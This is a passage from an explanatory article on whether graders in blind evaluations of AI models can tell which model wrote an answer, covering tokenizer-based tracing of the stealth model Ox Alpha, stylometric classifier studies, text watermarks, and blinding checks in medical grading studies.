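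A provider could also fake the counts. Xi tried this by passing requests to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while reporting the token counts that GLM-5.3 would have given. The fake passed the tokenizer test as GLM. Xi noticed the mismatch only by asking the model its name, since Kimi had no instructions to hide it.

The case for Z.ai was strong because other evidence was consistent with the token counts. Of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, 48 had the same input limit as Ox Alpha, and only 6 of those also had the same output limit. When Xi also compared reasoning settings, only Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and a label for the latest GLM still matched. Zhang reports that lizikk_zhu sent the same videos to Ox Alpha and an earlier Z.ai model and found that the token counts matched as the length and resolution changed. Ox Alpha also returned an error code, 1210, that lizikk_zhu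 recognised from Z.ai's systems.

Xi kept dated measurements from 23 August but didn't publish a prediction that day, so readers have to trust Xi's records. Riley's article, however, was published that day and reported that unclecode's tool had matched Ox Alpha to GLM-5.3 on six of nine tests, including all four token counts. No other company's best candidate matched on more than two of the token counts.

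#### What a grader would need

These tests require sending the model chosen texts and reading the token counts that come back. A grader who receives only a finished answer can do neither. Counting the answer's tokens wouldn't help, because the grader doesn't know which tokenizer the model used.

Even direct access to a model isn't always enough to identify its developer. A stealth model named Big Pickle had been on OpenCode's own service for more than eight months when Xi examined it in August, and its developer was still anonymous. The service gave no usable token counts, so Xi couldn't run the tokenizer test. Xi guessed from the model's input limit, with low to medium confidence, that it was GLM-5 or GLM-5.1.

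A grader without access could still read other people's results, but only if they knew the code name. A blind pairwise comparison labels the answers "Model A" and "Model B", so the grader has no code name to search for.

### The other theories about Ox Alpha

On 21 August, a day after Ox Alpha appeared, Wallstreetcn ran a headline that correctly linked it to an unreleased Z.ai model. By 23 August, the site had run another headline questioning whether the model was Z.ai's or someone else's.

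On 22 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that Z.ai was still the leading theory, but that a rival analysis pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. The article also quotes the analyst Andrew Curran, who thought people had become more doubtful overnight. The doubt came from a different reading of the tokenizer evidence, according to which Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, a tokenizer that OpenAI developed and an odd choice for a Chinese company. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, went further in its newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*. It stated as fact that the model used OpenAI's tokenizer, and said that speculation had shifted to Microsoft.

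Tokenizers often share part of their structure, as Xi points out, so a few test strings may be consistent with more than one tokenizer. That could be why one group of testers concluded that the tokenizer was OpenAI's and another that it was Z.ai's, although nobody seems to have traced the mistake. Both claims would have looked equally technical to someone searching that week, and most readers couldn't tell which testers had used the better strings.

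Other theories had less evidence behind them. Vague posts by Google employees led many people to think Ox Alpha was a version of Google's Gemini, according to DEJAN. Some testers guessed Xiaomi, which had tested models anonymously before. On 24 August the Mastodon user hrbrmstr (2026), who had tried Ox Alpha on a data-reporting task, strongly doubted it came from a laboratory in the Asia-Pacific region. A search could also lead to Hugging Face's *ox-alpha* page, which presented the model as an internal experiment by unnamed creators and repeated details from OpenRouter's listing. Z.ai later published the model on Hugging Face under its own account.

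DeepLearning.AI's newsletter also counted the word "Alpha" as evidence for Z.ai, because the company had used it for Pony Alpha. But Xi lists ten stealth models whose developers are now known, and all ten had "Alpha" in their names. They came from six companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

On 26 August, Z.ai confirmed in its announcement, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, that it had previewed the model as Ox Alpha. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported the release the same day, and Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) followed on 27 August. Z.ai told Bloomberg that it had taken the code name from a film showing in China, so the zodiac would not have helped identify the developer this time.

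The search looked more straightforward in hindsight than it had been. In a heading in an article published after the confirmation, Zhang wrote that the community worked out the model's identity within 24 hours. Some people did, but two days after Ox Alpha appeared they were losing confidence, and the newsletter reported that the evidence now favoured Microsoft.

### When the search gives the wrong name

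People who believed that Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's were wrong, but the belief could still have affected how they judged its answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people compare Hunter Alpha with an equally good model. Four in ten have read that it is DeepSeek's, which makes them 10 percentage points more likely to vote for it. The formula from the first section, w + r × d, then gives an observed win rate of 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.54, so Hunter Alpha would gain about 28 rating points from DeepSeek's reputation.

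A blinding check could miss this. If the organisers asked these voters who had built the model and counted only the correct answers, they would find that nobody had identified it and might conclude that the blinding had worked. To detect the problem, they would also have to record the wrong answers and check whether people who named DeepSeek had scored the model differently.

When a search turns up several names, each can have its own effect. The term r × d then becomes a sum:

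total shift = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

Here p₁ is the share of voters who believe the first name and d₁ is how much this belief shifts their votes, and so on for the other names. Suppose that 20% of the people judging Ox Alpha think it is Z.ai's, which makes them 10 percentage points less likely to vote for it. Some Americans might react this way because the US government put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in 2025. Another 10% think it is Microsoft's and 10% think it is Google's, and either belief makes them 10 points more likely to vote for it. The total shift is −0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.

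That balance would last only while each theory kept the same share of believers. If half of the people who suspected Z.ai read the newsletter and switched to Microsoft, the total would become −0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.02. The model would gain about 14 rating points without any change to it or its answers.

It is unknown how often people look up a code name before judging the answers, because none of the accounts of the three models includes a count, as the ICML survey did for reviewers and papers. These are cases of public guessing, and the people who post theories are probably more curious about a model's origin than most of its users. Hunter Alpha processed more than a trillion tokens, but that figure doesn't show how many of its users had heard the DeepSeek rumour or cared about it.

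## Software that tells models apart by their text

The people who traced Ox Alpha to Z.ai could send it any text and compare the token counts that came back, but a grader in a blind test has only the answer. Software can often identify the model from the answer alone. People seem to be much worse at this, so the software's accuracy is a poor guide to how many voters recognise a model.

### A classifier for five chatbots

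In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to identify which model wrote an answer. They collected 11,000 answers to the same set of prompts from each of five chat models: GPT-4o (which they call ChatGPT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the other 1,000.

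The classifier is built on an existing language model that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising it. An added final step converts those numbers into five scores, one for each chat model, and the classifier picks the model with the highest score. During training, a computer compares the scores with the true source of each answer and adjusts the classifier so that the true source would score a little higher next time.

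The classifier was right on 97.1% of the answers it hadn't seen before, while random guessing would be right on 20%. When the researchers trained classifiers to choose between only two of the models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT versus DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini versus DeepSeek.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type all sorts of requests, so it matters whether a classifier still works on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Sun and colleagues tested this with four smaller models. A classifier trained on mostly artificial conversations was right 96.3% of the time on new conversations of the same kind, and 89.9% and 92.4% of the time on two collections of real users' conversations.

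The researchers did far worse when they tried it themselves. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, they could tell two models apart only 60% to 70% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. The announcement doesn't give the number of texts or the pairs of models, so this figure is rough. The researchers were also studying the differences between models, and most voters have probably thought about those differences less, although someone who uses one chatbot every day might recognise it more quickly.

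The gap between 65% and 97% has a large effect on ratings. In one of the first section's illustrations, three voters in ten favour a company and know that it wrote one of the two answers. Their preference makes them 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the answer they think is the company's. If they identify that answer correctly 60% to 70% of the time, the company's model gains a false lead of about 8 to 17 rating points. At 97%, the lead would be about 39 points.

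### What gives a model away

To find out what the classifier was relying on, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What the researchers did to the answers | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% |
| Removed punctuation, formatting and other special characters | 95.1% |
| Removed special characters and shuffled the words | 88.9% |
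| Removed special characters and shuffled the letters | 39.1% |
| Kept the formatting and replaced the text with "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Had another model paraphrase them | 91.4% |
| Had another model translate them into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Had another model summarise them in a paragraph | 58.1% |

Each classifier trained on the altered text, so these figures measure how much information about the source remained in it. A classifier trained only on unaltered answers might do much worse on shuffled or translated ones.

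Shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only about six points more than removing the special characters had, so most of the information is in which words a model uses and how often. For example, Claude used the very common words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models did, a difference that a reader would be unlikely to notice in a single letter.

Other habits are easier to see, and a person could learn to look for them. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly", while Claude often referred back to the request with phrases such as "based on the text". A classifier given only the first token of an answer was right about half the time. ChatGPT also tended to put key points in bold under headings, whereas many of Claude's answers had neither.

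It is more surprising that paraphrasing made so little difference. The paraphrases kept some of the original wording, which could partly explain this, but the translations into Chinese can't have kept much of it, and the classifier did just as well on those. The models must also differ in what they include. The researchers had a language model describe the differences, and it described ChatGPT's answers as detailed and Claude's as concise. Summarising removes much of that detail, which may be why it reduced accuracy more than paraphrasing or translation did.

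Asking every model in a blind test to write in the same format would do little to stop software from telling them apart. When Sun and colleagues told the four smaller models to use plain text without lists or bold type, the software's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. When they asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy was 93.0%. A uniform format might do more to stop people from recognising a model, since it removes some of the features they can see, but the study did not test this.

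A much simpler classifier, which looked only at how often words and pairs of words appeared, was still right 85.5% of the time among the five chat models. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues had found in an earlier paper, *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), that classifiers using counts of words, characters and parts of speech did nearly as well as neural networks at telling human writing from that of models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA.

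### How small clues add up

A classifier based on word counts combines many pieces of evidence, each of which may be weak. Suppose that either ChatGPT or Claude wrote the letter to the landlord, and that before reading it you think each equally likely. The features in this table are of the kind that Sun and colleagues describe, but the percentages are invented:

| Feature of the answer | Share of ChatGPT's answers | Share of Claude's answers | Ratio |
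|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Certainly" | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Contains "such as" | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Contains bold text | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Does not contain "based on" | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

The ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. If the answer has all four features, the odds that ChatGPT wrote it are:

final odds = starting odds × 6 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.2

The starting odds are 1 to 1, so the final odds are 21.6 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. Most of the increase comes from the opening word. If the answer doesn't open with "Certainly", the first ratio becomes 88% divided by 98%, or about 0.9, and the probability falls to 76%.

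Software can tell models apart without the opening word because it can combine clues too weak for a person to notice. Twenty words with a ratio of only 1.2 each would give odds of 1.2 to the twentieth power, or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. To do the same, a reader would have to know how often each model uses each of the twenty words, count them, and multiply the ratios.

This calculation treats the features as independent, but they often aren't. An answer with headings is more likely to have bold text too, so counting both at full weight would exaggerate the odds. Classifiers can learn to give overlapping clues less weight.

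Smith et al. (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, measure the same kind of evidence with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a feature and a model, it is:

PMI = log2(share of the model's texts with the feature / share of all texts with the feature)

If half the answers come from each model, 7% of all answers open with "Certainly". The PMI is then log2(12/7), or about 0.8, for ChatGPT, and log2(2/7), or about −1.8, for Claude. The difference, about 2.6, is log2(6), where 6 is the ratio in the table. Adding such differences is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

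The starting odds also matter, because Chatbot Arena has hundreds of models rather than two. If ChatGPT wrote only one answer in ten, and the other models all had Claude's habits, the starting odds would be 1 to 9. The same four clues would then give odds of 2.4 to 1, or a probability of about 71%. So a voter who sees "Certainly" and feels sure it's ChatGPT may be forgetting how many other models could have written the answer.

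### Where fingerprints come from

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) investigated how models develop a recognisable vocabulary without their developers intending it. They began with six public models that had learned to continue a text but not yet to chat, gave them the openings of web pages, and collected up to a million continuations from each. A neural classifier identified which model had written a continuation 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% for random guessing.

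Some of the giveaways pointed to the training data. One Japanese developer's model often produced "XXXX", a common placeholder for a removed email address or telephone number. Qwen2, whose training data included a lot of Chinese, produced a code that forms part of Chinese characters. A model learns to imitate its training texts, so its output also carries traces of how its developer chose and cleaned them.

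Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models on identical data, to see whether they could still tell them apart. In each comparison below, they had three models that differed in one respect, so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time:

| What differed between the three models | Accuracy using word counts | Accuracy of the neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (0.5, 1 or 3 billion) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
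| Learning rate (how large each adjustment in training is) | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay (how strongly training keeps parameters small) | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Random seed (starting parameters and order of the training texts) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Starting parameters only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

Even models that saw the same texts in a different order ended up with slightly different vocabularies. These effects are small, and those of text order and starting parameters shrank as training continued from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens. Commercial developers use different data, model sizes and settings all at once, so their models should diverge more.

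The later training that turns a model into a chatbot probably adds to the differences between models. Sun and colleagues compared four chat models with their versions from before this training. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time for the chat models and 87.3% for the earlier versions. When it saw only the formatting, it was right 77.7% and 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of the formatting that a voter might recognise therefore seems to come from chat training.

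A model can also pick up another model's distinguishing features by training on text that the other model wrote, and developers sometimes use such synthetic data. When Sun and colleagues trained two different models on the same set of ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained two copies of one model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

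A classifier of this kind has to choose from the models it knows, even if the right one isn't among them, which is a problem for anyone trying to identify a stealth model by its style. Sun and colleagues left each model out of the training in turn and had the classifier match its answers to one of the others. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. People made a similar mistake with Hunter Alpha, an unreleased Xiaomi model, when they attributed it to the Chinese developer they were expecting a release from.

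### Close relatives and disguised answers

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for a classifier tested on eight models newer than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek-V4. The classifier identified the correct model 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing.

Modarres and colleagues had more models to tell apart than Sun did, used a simpler classifier, and had fewer than 800 answers from each model, compared with Sun's 11,000. Their lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that models have become more alike.

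The researchers removed the obvious clues in stages. Cutting words from the beginning and end of each answer reduced accuracy to 76.1%. Also removing the formatting lowered it to 71.9%, and then removing capitals, punctuation and emojis lowered it to 67.0%. When another model paraphrased each answer before all these removals, accuracy was still 55.9%.

Accuracy fell fastest for a classifier that used only the most visible features, such as length, headings, lists, punctuation and repetition. It was right 52.4% of the time on the original answers and 23.1% after the full treatment. People who recognise a model by its layout would probably lose most of that ability after the same treatment, while software could still use the vocabulary.

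Accuracy also depended heavily on the task:

| Type of request | Accuracy among eight models |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining given sources | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a given text | 35.9% |

There were only 40 prompts of each type, so small differences mean little, but the drop for the last two is large. A model that is rewriting somebody else's text can vary the content and structure less. If the visitor to Chatbot Arena had pasted in a finished letter and asked for a more polite version, the answers would have been much harder to identify than two letters written from scratch. The classifier also did worse on short texts, and was right only 22% to 27% of the time when given 50 words of the paraphrased and stripped text.

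Comparing each answer with other models' answers to the same prompt made identification easier. One version of the classifier used a numerical summary of each answer's meaning and was right 66.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.8% when the researchers subtracted the average summary of all eight models' answers to that prompt, which removed what the answers shared because of the question. A voter who sees two letters side by side may get a little of the same benefit, since the differences show which features the request didn't dictate, though two answers give far less to compare than eight.

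#### Models from the same family

Models from the same developer are harder to tell apart. Accuracy for pairs of Meta's Llama models was between 61.4% and 72.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues had found a similar difficulty with four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where accuracy for pairs was between 63.1% and 85.5%. This hardly matters for most questions about bias, because a voter who mistakes one Llama model for another still knows that Meta made it.

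Modarres and colleagues also looked at distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The classifier could tell student from teacher 74.6% of the time for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. This is compatible with Sun's finding that models inherit fingerprints from synthetic data, because a student can resemble its teacher more than it resembles any other model and still differ enough for software to separate them.

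The researchers gave two models extra training on mathematics problems and then varied how strongly that training affected the answers. The classifier distinguished the adapted model from the original more easily when the effect was stronger. But it had difficulty telling adjacent strengths apart, and for the Llama model its results were mostly close to chance.

All these figures assume that somebody has collected answers from the right candidate models and trained a classifier on them. Ordinary voters are unlikely to do this. Someone who wanted to rig a ranking would have more reason to, and researchers have built classifiers for Chatbot Arena to see how well that would work.

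### Watermarks

Stylistic fingerprints are accidental, but developers can also mark their models' text on purpose. The EU's AI Act now requires text, images, audio and video from AI systems to carry a machine-readable mark. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this duty began on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to smaller ones.

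The law requires the mark to show that the content is artificial, but not to identify the developer. A text watermark can still reveal the developer because each company has its own key.

#### How a key marks a text

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The system normally uses a random number to choose between the likely ones. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and usually it doesn't matter which. Watermarking replaces the random number with one that depends on a secret key and the previous few words.

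Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A simplified form of it works like this:

1. The system draws two candidates for the next word, using the model's own probabilities. Both draws may produce the same word.
2. A formula combines the key, the preceding words and each candidate to give that candidate a label of 0 or 1. Without the key, the labels look random.
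3. The system keeps the candidate labelled 1. If both have the same label, it picks one at random.
4. The process starts again for the next word, with new labels.

Someone who has the key can later work out the label of every word in the text. In text without the watermark, about half of the labels will be 1. In watermarked text the share will be higher:

expected share of 1s = 1/2 + q/4

Here q is the probability that the two draws produce different words. If the words differ, at least one has the label 1 in three cases out of four, so the share is 75%. If they are the same, the share stays at 50% because there is no choice to make.

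A watermark is hard to detect in a short answer because there are few word choices to test. When "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, q is one half and the expected share of 1s is 62.5%. In a text with 24 such choices, that is 15 words with the label 1. Text without a watermark would have at least that many about 15% of the time, so this is very weak evidence. With 240 choices and 150 labels of 1, the share is the same, but text without a watermark would reach it less than once in 10,000 texts.

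Factual passages carry less of the signal for a different reason. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Once the model has written "Principia", only one next word is right, so q is close to zero and the key has almost no influence. The same applies to much computer code, and to proofreading, where nearly all the words are the original writer's.

#### What readers can notice

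The watermark shouldn't help an ordinary voter identify the model, because the labels are effectively random. The model chooses "overcast" in some sentences and "grey" in others, and overall it uses each about as often as it would without the watermark. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed an early version of the idea in 2022. Replying to a critic of Claude's watermark in the comments on *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he wrote that such choices are "not detectably different to the end user" from truly random ones.

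Tests of people's preferences support the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind gave some users of its Gemini models watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. In a controlled study, raters who compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side saw no difference in quality. A watermark is therefore unlikely to change a vote unless the voter can detect it.

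Software that detects AI writing without a key looks for stylistic habits, which people can also notice. Anthropic's examples are the models' frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences that deny one thing and then assert another.

#### Who can read Claude's watermark

When Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026, it said it would soon offer a detector, but as of early December there is no public one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Some businesses that need to check their own use of Claude also have access. Anyone can use a separate tool to check the signed label on a file such as an image, but that tool doesn't read the watermark in text. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks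 Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, also notes that most people can't test for the watermark.

Anthropic plans to widen access, and the Commission's voluntary code of practice also encourages this. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, signatories must provide detection tools to relevant groups such as users and researchers, in most cases free of charge.

The detector estimates only how likely it is that Claude had a part in producing a text. It can't identify text from another developer's model, because that developer will have a different key and perhaps a different method. A negative result doesn't show that a human wrote the text, or even that Claude didn't. The text might be too short, or somebody might have reworded it. Some older Claude models may also fail to leave a reliable mark when the user changes the settings that control word choice.

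#### What a public detector would do to a blind test

With a public detector, a voter on Chatbot Arena could check both letters before choosing between them. Anthropic watermarks the output of its supported models, even when people use them through other companies' services, so Claude's answers on the site should normally carry the watermark. A strong positive result for one letter would show that an Anthropic model wrote it. If both results were negative, the voter would learn little, because the detector can miss the watermark in text as short as a letter to a landlord.

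Even a positive result could mislead if the visitor had pasted in a letter that Claude wrote and asked for small corrections. Both models' answers might then contain Claude's watermark, even if neither model was Claude.

More detectors would make it easier to narrow down the source. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the signatories. Their models took all the top fifteen places on Arena's text leaderboard in November. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* reports that Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024. If all three offered public detectors, a voter could try each in turn.

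Few people would use such software just to vote on a letter. It takes deliberate effort, as searching for a code name does, so the main users would probably be people who already wanted to help or harm a particular company.

The site could have another model paraphrase every answer before showing it, since a complete rewrite removes a watermark, but voters would then be judging the paraphrase. Paraphrasing also wouldn't stop someone with a classifier, since Sun and colleagues could still identify the source of paraphrased answers 91.4% of the time.

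## Expert graders asked to guess the source

The simplest way to find out whether graders recognised the models is to ask them after they finish scoring. Several teams of medical researchers published such blinding checks in 2026, after asking doctors or psychologists to grade AI-written text.

Many medical studies don't report whether the graders were blind. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people judged a language model's output. Only 41 (29%) reported blinding the graders, 20 (14%) had not blinded them, and 80 (56%) gave no information. Even in the studies that reported blinding, the graders may not have stayed blind.

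### Three orthodontists and three models

In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote 60 messages from imaginary orthodontic patients and sent each one to all three models in English and in Turkish. Three orthodontists then scored the answers for empathy, accuracy and four other qualities. Every answer had its own code number, and the model's name was hidden.

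After the scoring, each orthodontist looked again at a random sample of 30 answers and guessed which model had written each one, or chose "unsure". They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time. Someone picking at random among three models would be right a third of the time, so Ozcan and Allaf adjusted for that:

chance-adjusted score = (accuracy − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means always right. The first orthodontist scored (0.42 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.13, and the other two scored 0.07 and 0.20. Ozcan and Allaf concluded that the answers didn't reliably reveal the model and that "the blind held during scoring".

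The published figures don't give enough detail to support that conclusion. Two of the three percentages are impossible with 30 guesses, since 11 correct guesses would be 37%, 12 would be 40% and 13 would be 43%. Only the 47% fits, as 14 out of 30. Ozcan and Allaf don't give the counts, but they may have left out the "unsure" answers, in which case the 42% could be 11 out of 26 and the 38% could be 11 out of 29. No single denominator up to 30 produces all three percentages, which makes sense if each orthodontist was unsure a different number of times. Ozcan and Allaf may instead have given partial credit. If each "unsure" earned a third of a point, 12⅔ points out of 30 would be 42% and 11⅓ would be 38%. The percentages alone aren't enough to work out the true denominators.

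Even 30 guesses per person would be a small sample. Fourteen right out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy of 28% to 66%. An orthodontist needed at least 15 right to reach a score that guessing would produce less than 5% of the time. Someone who could identify half of the answers would get fewer than 15 right 43% of the time.

All three orthodontists also scored above a third. If their percentages came from 90 independent guesses, luck alone would produce an average this high only about one time in 20. That is weak evidence that they recognised some of the answers, and the uneven mix of answers could explain part of the high average. Ozcan and Allaf had excluded 48 incomplete Turkish answers from Gemini, leaving 120 answers each from Claude and GPT-4o but only 72 from Gemini. An orthodontist who answered "Claude" every time would have been right about 38% of the time.

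An overall percentage can also hide a complete failure of blinding for one model. Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, compared with 265 for Claude's and 288 for GPT-4o's, so they may have been easy to spot. A random sample of 30 answers would contain about six from Gemini. An orthodontist who recognised all six and guessed at random on the other 24 would get 6 + 8 = 14 right, or 47%, which was the highest score anyone achieved.

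It is unclear whether this happened, because Ozcan and Allaf didn't publish the guesses for each model separately. It would matter because their main comparison of the three models used only the English answers. Gemini came first in that comparison, averaging 4.04 out of 5 against 3.86 for GPT-4o and 3.85 for Claude, but its lead disappeared once they adjusted for length.

#### A second check with clearer numbers

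Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, ran a similar check with five models: Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After two gastroenterologists had scored the models' answers to 24 questions, the researchers asked both doctors to name the model behind each of the 20 answers to four of those questions.

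One doctor got 5 out of 20 right and the other got 6, for a combined 27.5%, when guessing would give 20%. Each model had written exactly four of the answers, so naming the same model every time would also give 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14.6% to 43.9%, so the doctors' true accuracy could be no better than guessing or more than twice as good. Jiang and colleagues were therefore more cautious than Ozcan and Allaf. They found no consistent evidence that the doctors could recognise the models, but said they couldn't rule out partial recognition.

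With five options, the adjusted score is (0.275 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.09. The Carnegie Mellon researchers, who could tell two models apart 60% to 70% of the time, would score 0.2 to 0.4 on the same scale.

### Answers written with and without a guideline

Doctors did far better when they had to guess something other than the model. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a technique in which software searches a document for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The document was a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. Five models answered 50 questions with and without the technique, and three experts in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored the answers.

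In an earlier round, the system that had the guideline cited it in 89% of its answers. The other systems cited it in 6% to 25%, so the graders could easily have worked out which was which. For the next round, the researchers wrote a program that deleted citations and other mentions of the source from every answer. They also checked 50 answers by hand to make sure no medical content was lost. The experts scored the edited answers in a new random order and guessed, for each one, whether the model had used the guideline.

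The experts were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, but they were guessing each answer's condition, not its developer. All five models wrote answers under both conditions, so the result doesn't show that the experts could tell DeepSeek's answers from Mistral's.

Deleting the citations left at least one large clue, which was length. Answers written with the guideline averaged 264 words, and those written without it averaged 484. Of each model's two answers to the same question, the one written with the guideline was longer in only 4% of cases, so someone who saw the two side by side could have been right about 96% of the time by choosing the shorter one. The experts saw the answers in random order and couldn't apply that rule exactly, but the length must have helped. Vollmer and colleagues also suspect that answers based on the guideline were more complete and better supported, which an expert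 would notice.

They concluded that the blinding had failed and stopped relying on the experts' scores to measure the guideline's effect. The experts had agreed closely with one another (0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this didn't make their scores reliable, because three people who all expect guideline-based answers to be better would also agree.

The researchers gave most weight to their software's records rather than to the scores. The share of citations traceable to a passage the software had retrieved rose from 0% without the guideline to between 51% and 89% with it, depending on the model. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it measures something narrower. A model that hasn't received any passages can't cite them, so the increase doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

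The researchers also used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, as an automatic judge. It found false or invented claims in 42% of the answers written without the guideline and 4% of those written with it. On a five-point accuracy scale, the improvement was 0.64 points by the judge's scores and 0.61 by the experts'. This similarity is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had tested the judge against the same experts' scores and it could share the experts' bias.

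### When nearly every guess is wrong

In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote exposure hierarchies for 72 imaginary patients, and specialists wrote them for 18 of the same patients. People with body dysmorphic disorder are distressed by flaws in their appearance that others can barely see, if at all. One treatment has them gradually face situations they fear, such as going out without makeup. An exposure hierarchy is the therapist's list of these situations, ordered from easy to hard.

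Three psychologists scored all 90 lists. The researchers had told them that trainees had written the lists, so they had no reason to think about AI while scoring. Afterwards, the researchers told them that AI had written some of the lists and showed them 18 pairs, each with one list by GPT-5 and one by a specialist for the same patient. The psychologists had to pick the AI's list in each pair.

The three psychologists guessed the source correctly 17 times out of 54 (31.5%), when coin flips would have given about 27 correct answers. A result this far from half would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Individually, they got 10, 6 and 1 right out of 18 each.

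The third psychologist was wrong 17 times out of 18, a score too low to put down to guessing. Someone who saw no difference between the lists would get one or none right about once in 14,000 attempts at all 18. The psychologist must have separated the specialist-written lists from the others almost perfectly, but labelled them the wrong way round.

Jonathan and colleagues suggest that the psychologists expected AI to do poor work and so assumed that whichever list seemed worse came from AI. The psychologists had given the specialists and GPT-5 almost identical scores on four of five qualities. The specialists scored slightly higher on the fifth, how well a list covered the range of difficulty (4.54 against 4.39 out of 5). If so, the third psychologist took something about GPT-5's lists, perhaps their even structure, as a sign of expertise.

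The order of the lists could also explain the third psychologist's result, because the AI's list was always at the top of the screen. A psychologist who always chose the bottom list would have been wrong 18 times out of 18 without noticing any difference in the writing. Putting the AI's list at the bottom in half of the pairs would have ruled this out. Together, the other two psychologists were right 16 times out of 36 (44%), which is compatible with guessing.

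The wrong guesses couldn't have affected the scores in this study, because the psychologists believed that trainees had written everything. Without that cover story, a grader who disliked AI could have mistaken the specialists' work for AI output while scoring and marked it down.

An earlier study by the same research group had the opposite outcome. GPT-4 wrote similar lists for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and graders identified them 67% to 94% of the time. They also scored the specialists' lists clearly higher, so guessing that the worse list came from AI would have worked well. But both the model and the disorder changed between the two studies, and either could explain the different results.

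### Bang's blinding index

A plain accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between a grader who guesses wrongly and one who admits to having no idea. Researchers who run drug trials often use an index that does, which the statistician Heejung Bang proposed in 2004. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain how to calculate it separately for each group:

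Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

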